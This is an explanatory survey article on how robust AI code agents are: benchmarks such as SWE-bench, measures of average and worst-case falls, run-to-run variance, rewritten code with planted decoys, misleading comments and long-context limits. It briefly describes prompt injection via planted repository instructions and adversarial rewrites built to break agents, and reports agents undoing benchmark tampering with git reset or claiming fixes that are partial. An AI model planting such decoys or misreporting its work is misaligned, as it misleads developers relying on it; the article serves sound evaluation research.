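# Robustness of AI code agents: long contexts, consistency and verification of generated code

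## What is a code agent, and what would make it robust?

A code agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and takes in the results, repeating this until it judges the task done. The model itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, assembles the text the model receives at each step (the context) and runs the commands the model outputs. Programmers use code agents such as OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and restructure old code.

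Scaffolds differ. Among those that *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists, SWE-agent has special commands for searching, viewing and editing, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. The choice of scaffold changes results even when the model stays the same. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks, and it solved 11% with a plain command line and 18% with their special commands. Current models score far higher, but the scaffold still matters, so a claim about an agent's robustness has to specify both the model and the scaffold.

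Roughly speaking, a code agent is robust if it keeps succeeding when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. That input includes more than the user's request.

### One bug report, step by step

The web framework Django once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Two classes, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names, checked usernames against the same pattern, which ended in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break. The fix has to replace the dollar sign in both classes with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the fix. Suppose a user gives an agent only the title of the bug report, "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames".

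*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what comes before that sentence in Codex's context: a system message, definitions of the tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, standing instructions collected from several places, and the current directory. So before any work starts, the context may contain text from the agent's maker, a colleague who maintains the project's instructions, and whoever runs an outside tool that the user has connected. The report itself may come from a stranger on a public issue tracker. The main danger at this stage is misreading. For example, the report's title has "UsernameValidator" in the singular, but there are two classes to fix.

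Codex also gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan. A sensible-looking plan would be to find the pattern, correct it, add a test and run the test suite. This plan already contains the mistake, because it mentions only one pattern and Django has two. A model that follows it will fix one class and leave the other unchanged. In this case, the misleading text comes from the model itself rather than from an outsider.

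Next the agent has to find the code. The repositories in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, far more than could fit in a model's context window (the most text it can accept at once) at the time. The agent therefore searches for a likely word and opens some of the hits. SWE-agent's search returns at most 50 results, and its viewer shows at most 100 lines of a file. In Django the two patterns are about ten lines apart, so one view shows both; in a longer file it might not. The search may also turn up an outdated copy or a similar check unrelated to the bug. Anyone whose code, comments or documentation entered the repository can influence what the model reads, including an attacker who plants instructions in a file (prompt injection).

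The agent then edits the code. SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that looks for syntax errors and similar slips, on every edit and discards the invalid ones. A linter won't catch a valid pattern that now rejects legitimate names. The existing tests may not reveal a faulty repair either. If none of them tries a line break, they pass before and after the repair, whether or not it is right. The agent can write a new test, but if it believes that there is only one class to fix, it will probably test only that class.

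The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another command. The code changes made by then are the patch, which may fix only part of the problem even if, according to the message, the validators now reject line breaks.

Early mistakes in the loop are damaging because Codex appends each command and its output to the context, so a wrong assumption from the third step is still there at the thirtieth. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can lose information. The full record of actions and observations is called the trajectory.

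### How a benchmark decides that a patch is right

To measure any of this, researchers need tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and they mostly use unit tests to do it. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and checks the result. For the Django bug, it would pass a name with a line break to each validator and check that each one rejects it.

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by collecting such tests from the history of real projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 Python projects on GitHub and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the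 repository as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests used to evaluate its patch. The patch must pass both the tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it (FAIL_TO_PASS) and those that passed both before and after (PASS_TO_PASS). A partial fix therefore fails if the tests cover the part it misses.

Most of the recent evidence involves two later collections, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each task (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). A task was excluded if any one of its three reviewers had a serious complaint about a vague description or unfair tests. The final set has 500 tasks, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of them need only one or two changed lines. The SWE-Bench Pro benchmark has 1,865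 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 stay private as a check, and 276 come from the private code of startups. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files. Because larger changes leave more room for misunderstanding, Deng and colleagues add a written list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect.

The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the patch passes all the tests. It is also called pass@1, the chance of solving a task in a single attempt. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of faulty tests and solutions that had leaked into training data. It later withdrew its recommendation of Pro, also because of faulty tests, in *Separating signal from noise in coding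 evaluations*. Some faulty tests are acceptable in robustness studies. If a task's tests reject every reasonable patch, the agent fails both the original and the altered version, so including such tasks understates the drop in resolve rate.

### The average fall and the worst fall

A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to the agent's input, made or studied to see whether the result changes. The cleanest perturbations leave the correct answer unchanged, as when a user rewords the report or a colleague renames a local variable. A rewrite of code that preserves its behaviour is called a semantics-preserving transformation.

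Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the agent solves task $x$, and $\delta(x)$ for the same task after perturbation $\delta$. Two quantities then describe robustness over a set of perturbations $\Delta$:

$$\text{average fall} = p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim D}\,[\,p(\delta(x))\,]$$

$$\text{worst fall} = p(x) - \min_{\delta \in \Delta} p(\delta(x))$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that describes how often each perturbation in the set occurs. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time, and the task has ten equally common rewordings. The agent still succeeds 80% of the time on nine of them but always fails on the tenth. Its success rate falls by 8 percentage points on average and by 80 in the worst case.

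Which of the two matters depends on where the perturbation comes from. Natural perturbations, such as typing errors, differences in house style and routine tidying, arise in ordinary work and aren't chosen to cause harm. The average is the right measure for these, as long as $D$ resembles real use. Adversarial perturbations come from someone looking for a change that breaks the agent, and an attacker who finds the tenth wording will use it every time. A company whose agent works only on its own staff's requests and code could reasonably accept the 8 points. If the agent also reads reports from the public, the 80 points are the relevant figure.

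Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues make the choice of $D$ explicit in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026). They wrote a small programming language whose programs rewrite a repository at random without changing what it does, so anyone can see which rewrites an average covers. Their generator doesn't use the agent's results, whereas an adversary would use them to keep the damaging variants and drop the rest. The average fall is therefore a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do with the same rewrites. The worst fall is harder to measure because there are far too many ways to reword a report or rewrite a repository to try them all. A search can find a bad case but can seldom show that no worse one exists.

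### Noise in the prompt and noise in generation

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the wider field, adds a second source of disturbance to the one outside the model discussed so far, and uses a code agent to illustrate both. Noise in the prompt arises when users describe the same problem in different words or paste in long code examples, and the survey's definition also covers hostile text. Noise in generation arises as the model tries to produce code that is consistent and runs, which for a hard problem means splitting the work, retrieving what it needs and generating in several steps. This second kind includes the effect of sampling settings and small errors that grow from one step to the next.

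Zhang and colleagues file both under "adversarial robustness", spelling mistakes included, which is broader than the usual sense of the word. Their printed equation is also loose, since it mixes the scoring of a model with the search for better model parameters. The idea behind it is simple enough. Add up the error on the original input, the error on the perturbed input and the disagreement between the two outputs, and take the perturbation that makes the sum largest:

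$$R = \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\big[\,L(f(x),y) + \alpha\,L(f(x'),y') + \beta\,d(f(x),f(x'))\,\big], \quad x' = \delta(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $y$ is the right answer to the original, and $y'$ is the right answer to the perturbed version. $L$ measures error, $d$ measures disagreement, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A lower $R$ means a more robust model. Replacing the maximum with an average gives the average-case version.

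The separate disagreement term $d$ should compare what patches do rather than how they read, because two correct patches can look quite different. An agent that makes the same mistake every time also gets a perfect score of zero on $d$. Sometimes $y'$ should differ from $y$. If the request changes from rejecting a trailing line break to silently removing it, the correct patch changes even though most of the request's wording stays the same.

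In an agent, the two kinds of noise are harder to tell apart because each output goes back into the context. The plan with one pattern in it began as a generation error and became part of the prompt one step later.

### Why one run proves little

Noise in generation makes it harder to measure the effect of noise in the prompt, because the same agent, given the same task in the same words, may succeed on one run and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from another Django task, which called for a new method in a class named Paginator. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first went straight to a file it had assumed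 was the right one, put the method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, was set to zero, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests still leave some variation.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed in resolve rate by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The largest average fall that Mahmud and colleagues measured was 6.7 points, so comparing only one run per condition could easily hide an effect of that kind or make one appear where none exists.

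Their three models were open-weight and well behind the best of late 2026. Stronger models may be steadier, but the evidence is mixed. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test on 32 web applications, Claude Fable 5's grade varied very little over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by about 0.025, and the gap between those two was 0.001.

An overall score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the mid-range model GLM-5.1 in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Of the 32 test scenarios, the model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

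Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in the 60,000 trajectories, pass@1 in one scaffold was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was only 15.5%. The pass@5 rate is useful only to someone who can identify a correct patch among the five.

The remedy is to repeat the runs on both the original and the perturbed task, as Mahmud and colleagues do. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect, and quadruples when the effect is halved. At the typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent, and a difference of 1 point takes about 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% false-alarm threshold.

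Pairing makes better use of the same budget. The experimenter runs the same tasks in both forms, subtracts the success rates task by task and averages the differences, so a hard task affects both sides equally. Pairing also shows which tasks account for a difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cautionary case in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, after one run each, and a single task had contributed an advantage of 0.300.

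The worst fall needs even more care, because the lowest of many noisy results is likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of 20 variants, so the true worst fall is zero, and the experimenter runs each variant five times. There is about a 70% chance that at least one variant will succeed two times or fewer, which would look like a fall of 40 points or more. Such a variant has to do badly again in fresh runs before anyone reports it as the worst case.

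## Does the agent still succeed when the same task or code is written differently?

The simplest way to study this question is to give a model different versions of one function or short programming problem, without a repository or tools, and compare its answers. These tests need few resources and are easy to interpret, but they measure only the model rather than the whole agent.

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models what a function returns for a given input. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 used short functions written by a language model, and 479 used solutions that people had submitted to the programming site LeetCode. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

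Some of the rewrites changed only the form of the code. Replacing names with placeholders such as `Var_1` lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Making conditions needlessly complicated lowered it by 1.6 points, adding code that never runs by 6.5, and all three changes together by 14.0. Renaming lowered accuracy more when the old names were more informative. The drop was 8.2 points on the LeetCode functions but only 2.4 on the others, where every function already had the generic name `f`.

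Other rewrites added false text. Lam and colleagues had GPT-4o write comments that contradicted the code, then inserted them after a manual check. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points. Similar messages in print statements lowered it by 13.3 points, so the problem wasn't specific to comments. Plausible but wrong hints about the result lowered it by 11.1 points on average, and by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the LeetCode functions.

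The right answer stays the same in all these cases, but the mistakes differ. A model that fails after renaming was relying on names to follow the logic. Being misled by a false comment is more understandable, since comments in real projects are usually true. Three reasoning models were less affected by most of the changes, though they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. Today's code agents run on reasoning models, so the averages above probably overstate how sensitive they are to these changes.

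### When the rewrite changes the task

In *CHAIN-OF-CODE COLLAPSE*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) reworded the problem instead of the code. They had a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, rewrite each of 100 LeetCode problems in seven ways. Some rewrites turned the problem into a story or game, and others moved it to another subject, so that an "array of integers" became "daily revenue". Nine models then tried to solve the rewritten problems.

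Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 90% of the original problems, 63% of those rewritten as stories and 36% of the stories with a new subject. One problem required every window of neighbouring numbers to meet a condition. When the numbers became task priorities, Claude restated the rule correctly but wrote code that checked each number separately.

Other models seemed to benefit from rewording, but the paper's results are inconsistent. LLaMA's reported score rose by 35 points when the examples in the problem changed, but the breakdown by difficulty implies a rise of only 12. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 7 points on stories in one table and lost 3 in the other. Claude's large drop appears in both tables, so that finding is more reliable.

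Some of the rewrites probably changed the task, too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well they preserved the original logic on a scale from 1 to 10. Stories averaged 8.9, but problems with supposedly irrelevant constraints averaged only 3.8. One such constraint was that the input is a palindrome. A program that relies on this is correct for the new problem but may fail the old tests. The model that wrote the rewrites could solve only 19% of the original problems, so it probably got some requirements wrong as well.

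In one rewrite, Roh and colleagues reversed the goal of the task, for instance from maximising a quantity to minimising it. They acknowledge that the tests still expected the original answers, so a model could fail by following the new instructions and pass by ignoring them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 95% to 43%, and Claude's from 90% to 15%, but because of this mismatch the scores are weak evidence about robustness.

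If a rewrite preserves the task, the old tests still apply. If it drops a requirement, several programs may be reasonable even though the tests accept only one, and the best response might be to ask the user. If it reverses the goal, the tests have to change. A study that mixes these cases will count some sensible behaviour as failure.

### Rewriting a whole repository

Rewrites of code are easier to check than rewrites of prose, because researchers can run the code. Mahmud and colleagues used 14 semantics-preserving transformations in their study of code agents. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement or renaming a local variable. Others add clutter, such as a condition that is always true. Two add decoys, in the form of a string or a method name that also occurs in the issue.

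Suppose a shop's issue tracker has the report "`apply_discount` accepts expired coupons", and the faulty method belongs to a class named `Cart`. Another file contains this class:

```python
class Invoice:
    def total(self, items):
        if self.member:
            return sum(items) * 0.9
        else:
            return sum(items)
```

After a branch swap and a planted dead method, it looks like this:

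```python
class Invoice:
    def total(self, items):
        if not (self.member):
            return sum(items)
        else:
            return sum(items) * 0.9

    def apply_discount(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            rate = 0
            return rate
```

The totals are the same as before, and nothing calls the new method. But an agent that searches for `apply_discount` now finds two definitions, and the wrong one is in a class that handles discounts.

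Keeping behaviour unchanged is harder in a repository than in a single function. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text. Even an uncalled method can affect behaviour if its class inspects its own contents. The transformations therefore skip any place where safety is uncertain. To check them, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one wherever it would fit in three large projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. They also tested every rewritten repository before giving it to an agent, requiring that the target bug was still present and that everything that worked before still worked. Neither check can detect a change in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

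The sampling program picks three of the 14 transformations at random. For each one, it always includes the files that need fixing, then draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each remaining source file with that probability. It then rewrites 70% of the suitable places in the included files. For decoys, it uses up to five terms from the issue and normally at most ten files per term. Without these limits, agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original code with `git reset`.

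The experiment covered 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all of them, so success rates had room to fall. Mahmud and colleagues tested eight agents, combining each of four models (Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B) with two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode is more elaborate, with separate tools for searching and editing and the ability to delegate work to subagents. Each agent attempted every task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 rewritten versions, making 17,280 runs in total.

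Resolve rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of scaffold, model and benchmark, and the fall was statistically significant in six. If rewriting had no effect, chance alone should produce fewer than one such result. The averages over the four models were:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Original resolve rate | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 |
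| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 |

No model was the most robust in every setting. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent and 5.2 with OpenCode. Opus with mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, the largest drop in the study. A buyer who wants a robust agent should therefore test the model and scaffold together on code like their own.

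Costs rose more consistently than failures. Successful runs cost more in all eight combinations on Verified, by up to 23%, mostly because the agents read more text at each step. The number of steps never rose by more than 10%. On Pro, costs clearly rose only for the OpenCode agents.

The records of individual runs show how harmless changes led to failure. Opus searched for a term from an issue and was sidetracked by planted strings. Kimi saw a test fail, blamed a string that a transformation had split in two, and submitted its own faulty patch without trying to repair it. In another run, Opus also tidied up the strange code, which made its patch larger and more likely to break something.

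### Why random rewrites understate the worst case

The program samples rewrites at random and doesn't search for ones that hurt the agent, so the average fall is only a lower bound on the worst one. A task's worst rewrite must lower success at least as much as its average rewrite, and a hostile author could make many other changes. The worst fall is probably much larger than the average. Three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall, so they fell by an average of nearly 40 points, while the other 23 fell by about 2.5. Even for those three tasks, the fall is averaged over 20 random versions. Some of this concentration may be luck, since 20 runs per condition is few for a single task. At least one task also improved sharply, gaining 55 points under OpenCode with MiniMax.

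The study's design suits averages better than worst cases. Let $R$ be the total number of runs on rewritten code and $K$ the number of runs on each version. Let $\sigma^2$ measure how much the true success rate varies between versions, and $\nu$ the average noise between runs on the same version. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

For a fixed budget this is lowest when $K = 1$, so it's best to use a new version for every run. But with only one run per version, you can't tell whether a failure was caused by the rewrite or by bad luck.

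The lower bound also depends on a good estimate of the average. Mahmud and colleagues report approximate confidence intervals, which may be somewhat too narrow. A stricter method has a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any fall they found, so it couldn't confirm a fall in any single combination. The pattern across all 16 combinations is more convincing than the result for any one.

### Forgetting the familiar version

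An agent may do worse on rewritten code because it no longer recognises a project from its training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by rewording the issues, reordering definitions within files and rewriting the code near the bug. They also gave the agent false names for the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator restored the real names in the agent's commands before they ran.

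Together, these changes lowered four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the false names lowered them more than any other single change. The same changes didn't lower success on tasks more recent than the models, although they did make those tasks more expensive to solve. This suggests that bad names weren't the main problem, even though a name like `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries would slow anyone down.

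Chen and colleagues also found direct signs of memorisation when they showed models fragments of the issues without access to the repositories. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model produced details it could not have got from the prompt, such as the affected files or the logic of the fix. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual patch or tests.

This affects how to interpret the results of Mahmud and colleagues, whose tasks also come from public projects. They may have found smaller drops in success partly because their transformations left file and class names unchanged, which removed fewer familiar cues. On private code that no model has seen, rewriting may reduce success even less, and the agent's success rate on the original code would probably be lower than its benchmark score suggests.

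### Does it help that an agent can run code?

There is good reason to expect an agent to still succeed, because it can call a function to see what it returns. A model that answers once has to work out the result without running the code, and a false comment can mislead it. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested this idea on Claude Code and Codex with 25 tasks from two Java projects. The first rewrite of each task renamed about 900 identifiers, the second also restructured loops and conditions, and the third also reordered methods. Each agent attempted every version ten times.

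Neither agent did significantly worse on the rewritten versions. Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and Codex's changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points. Drăgoi contrasts this with earlier studies of models that answer once. In one of them, similar rewrites reduced seven models' success at program repair by 4% to 16%. The thesis attributes the difference mainly to the agents' ability to explore, run tests and correct themselves.

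That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The agents used newer models than the earlier studies did, and those models may be more robust. The score is also lenient because it measures the share of tests passed. Most of the tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, so a patch could miss the bug and still score close to 100. A resolve rate would count that patch as a failure. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same original and rewritten tasks, with and without the ability to run code, and count only complete solutions.

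Still, two of the three repository studies suggest that agents often compensate for unfamiliar code by doing more work. On Chen and colleagues' newer tasks, success held steady while costs rose, and Mahmud and colleagues found that cost rose in more cases than success fell. Drăgoi found no significant change in cost, although both agents tended to search and read more when the methods were reordered. But running code can't reveal what an ambiguous request meant, and an agent can misread the evidence it collects, as Kimi's failed test shows.

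### Training on badly written prompts

Cleaning up a prompt before the model answers it is a possible remedy, but it can lower accuracy because the cleanup may remove or change a requirement. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, had a much larger model clean up prompts containing misspellings, wrong words or paraphrases. On paraphrased prompts, the cleanup lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average, and in one case from 46.6% to 0.2%.

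Their own method, NTRL-Code, corrects noisy prompts only during training. The model first tries to correct the prompt, and the system discards the correction if it changes the length by more than half. The model then writes 64 programs from the corrected prompt. The system groups programs that have the same structure apart from variable names, and takes one from the largest group as the target. Next, the model writes programs from the original noisy prompt and gets a higher reward the more closely they resemble the target, with smaller rewards for producing a code block and avoiding repetition. After 100 rounds of training, the model answers noisy prompts directly.

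Across three benchmarks and three kinds of noise, the method raised the average accuracy of three open models by 3.0 to 4.0 points. Without the correction step, the smallest model did 2 to 3 points worse on average. Training on one benchmark also improved results on another by 1.1 to 1.7 points, so the model wasn't only memorising the noisy problems.

It is less clear whether this is robustness in the strict sense, because training could improve the model equally on clean and noisy prompts and leave the gap between them unchanged. The method also never runs the programs, so if most of the 64 share a bug, it rewards the bug. It needs access to the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. Yang and colleagues tested it on short programming problems rather than repositories, and they say it doesn't address missing or contradictory requirements. An agent that notices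 either problem in its requirements would do better to ask about it.

### Does secure code stay secure after rewording?

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) used reworded prompts to test three methods meant to make models write code with fewer security holes. SVEN adds a learned prefix to the prompt to steer the model towards safe code. SafeCoder trains the model on secure examples, and PromSec revises the prompt until an automatic checker finds no more holes.

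One rewording turned comments into a beginner's questions. SVEN's share of secure programs fell by 9 points from 93.7%, SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, and PromSec's rose from 88% to 90%. All three look fairly robust to the rewording, and even these small falls may not come from style alone. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which the original comment is "construct a command to get the userinfo". The beginner's version asks how to run a shell command using a username from a web request, which more directly suggests the dangerous solution.

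Another change reversed the security advice, from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". SVEN lost 13 points and SafeCoder lost 8. But this prompt asks for insecure code, so the result measures whether the method resists a bad instruction rather than whether it works with different wording.

All these scores come from static analysers, which inspect code without running it, so a program that does nothing useful can pass. Tessa and colleagues also checked whether the code worked. Before any rewording, only 7.0% of SVEN's programs, 10.2% of SafeCoder's and 15.5% of PromSec's were both secure and functional. With reversed advice, the figures were 9.3%, 9.4% and 17.6%. On this measure, the scores were about as low without adversarial conditions as with them, although the paper's abstract describes a collapse under those conditions.

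The combined scores also conflict with the unit-test results. They are supposed to count only programs that pass every check, including the unit tests, but the unit-test results show that only 3.1% of PromSec's programs were secure and functional after the advice was reversed, so a combined score of 17.6% is impossible. By the unit tests alone, the share of secure and functional programs fell from 13.3% to 3.1% for PromSec and from 5.8% to 1.3% for SVEN, while SafeCoder's stayed near 3%. The two measures give different results for the effect of reversing the advice, but on both, at least five out of six programs were insecure or broken with the original prompt.

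## Why does a longer context make code harder to use correctly?

A language model finds the relevant code in its context through a mechanism called attention. For every token it has read, the model keeps a key and a value, both of them lists of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares a query with every key and reads the values of the keys that match best, as *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes. The match scores become shares that add up to 1. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its share is

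$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose an agent is writing a call to `apply_discount`, and one token in the function's definition settles which argument comes first. That token scores 5 and every other token scores 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148 and $e^0$ is 1, the relevant token's share depends on how many others there are:

| Competing tokens | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
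| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% |

To keep its 60% share among 100,000 other tokens, the token would need a score of about 11.9. Training can teach a model to produce scores this high, and a real model makes many of these comparisons in parallel in each layer. Its performance therefore doesn't have to fall as sharply as the share in the table, although each added token still takes part of the same fixed total.

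The score also depends on distance. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context*, encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key, some quickly and some slowly. Beyond a few thousand tokens, only the slow pairs still affected the result. At that distance, the models could match a token to an identical one, but they couldn't match a description to the thing it described unless they first named it nearby. A small model looking for "the function that rejects expired coupons" might therefore miss a distant `apply_discount` that it would find by name.

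A longer context can make code harder to use correctly in four ways. The needed function may be in a part of the context that the model uses poorly. The model may confuse that function with a similar one. The number of tokens alone may reduce accuracy, even if the extra tokens are blank. And the answer may depend on several files, for example if one sets a coupon's expiry date, another sets the time zone and a third compares the two. Most benchmarks mix these effects, so a lower score at a greater length doesn't show which one caused it.

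### Position and distractors

The best-known position effect is "lost in the middle". Liu and colleagues found that models used facts at the start or end of a long prompt better than facts in the middle, giving a U-shaped accuracy curve. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), later work found the same pattern on questions that need several facts, and a larger drop in languages other than English. The models in the original study are now several generations old, and more recent results on code look different.

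Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, placed the code needed to answer a question at the start, middle or end of unrelated code. With 128,000 tokens of COBOL, a 1950s language that many banks and government agencies still use, the small model Granite-4-8B answered 20% of open questions correctly when the code was at the start, 32% when it was in the middle and 69% when it was at the end. Llama-3.1-405B scored 40%, 47% and 60% in the same positions. Both models were more accurate when the code was closer to the end, rather than least accurate when it was in the middle. Qwen3-30B-thinking, which reasons before it answers, stayed between 65% and 71% wherever the code was.

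A code agent that gives more weight to recent text may overlook the original request, which comes before all the file contents and test output that the agent adds.

Maharaj and colleagues also inserted code unrelated to the question. Their figures don't clearly support their description of the models as brittle when irrelevant material is present. On Java questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-405B answered 49% to 54% of open questions correctly with the irrelevant snippet, compared with 47% in the ordinary test at that length. The contexts differed in other ways, so the snippet may still have lowered accuracy. But it was a weak distractor because, by design, it did not resemble the correct answer.

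Similar code should do more damage than unrelated code. In the numerical example, one token with a score of 4 takes as much attention as 55 tokens with a score of 0. When Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for functions related to a given one in *LONGCODEU*, it often returned functions that looked similar or shared words with it but did something different, or even the opposite. The planted strings that sidetracked Claude Opus 4.5 in the experiment by Mahmud and colleagues were also distractors of this kind.

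### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the necessary information at the start and the question at the end. For the coding problems, the information was a function's header and description. In a separate test, they asked each model to recite the whole problem word for word to check whether it could still find the text.

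A model can find the relevant text in a long context and still fail to use it correctly. With about 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

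The filler in these tests was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's score on the coding problems still fell by 19.4 points. When they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, the score fell from 57.3% to 7.3%.

The masked tokens received no attention, so the shrinking shares in the table above can't explain that loss. That leaves the distance between the information and the question. Another version of the test put the spaces first and the information right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B, so extra tokens seem to hurt even when the distance stays the same. Oddly, masking hurt Llama more than spaces did. Part of the loss from masking may occur because ordinary training text contains nothing like a prompt with a gap of 30,000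 positions.

Larger commercial models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's coding score fell by 3.1 points, or about five problems. Gemini 2.0 lost 11.0 points with 7,500 spaces but only 1.8 with 30,000, which doesn't look like an effect of length. Claude's row for coding is identical to its row for adding numbers, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The evidence that length alone seriously harms coding therefore comes from two small open models released in 2024.

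Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a general long-context test. The method depends on an accurate copy, which is harder to get when the relevant code is spread over a repository. Trimming an agent's context as it works applies the same idea. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy when their context stays short, and *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cut code agents' input by 9% to 50% with comparable pass rates.

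### Looking up one fact or gathering many

In March 2025, Li and colleagues published scores for nine models on eight kinds of question about real Python code, in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Their main conclusion is that performance drops sharply beyond 32,000 tokens. The results for GPT-4o show that this depends on the question:

| Task for GPT-4o | Score, up to 8,000 tokens | Score, 64,000–128,000 tokens |
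|---|---|---|
| List every function | 85.4 | 31.4 |
| Find the functions most similar to a given one | 72.5 | 34.4 |
| Find the function that fits a description | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| Find the lines where a variable changes | 92.0 | 87.1 |
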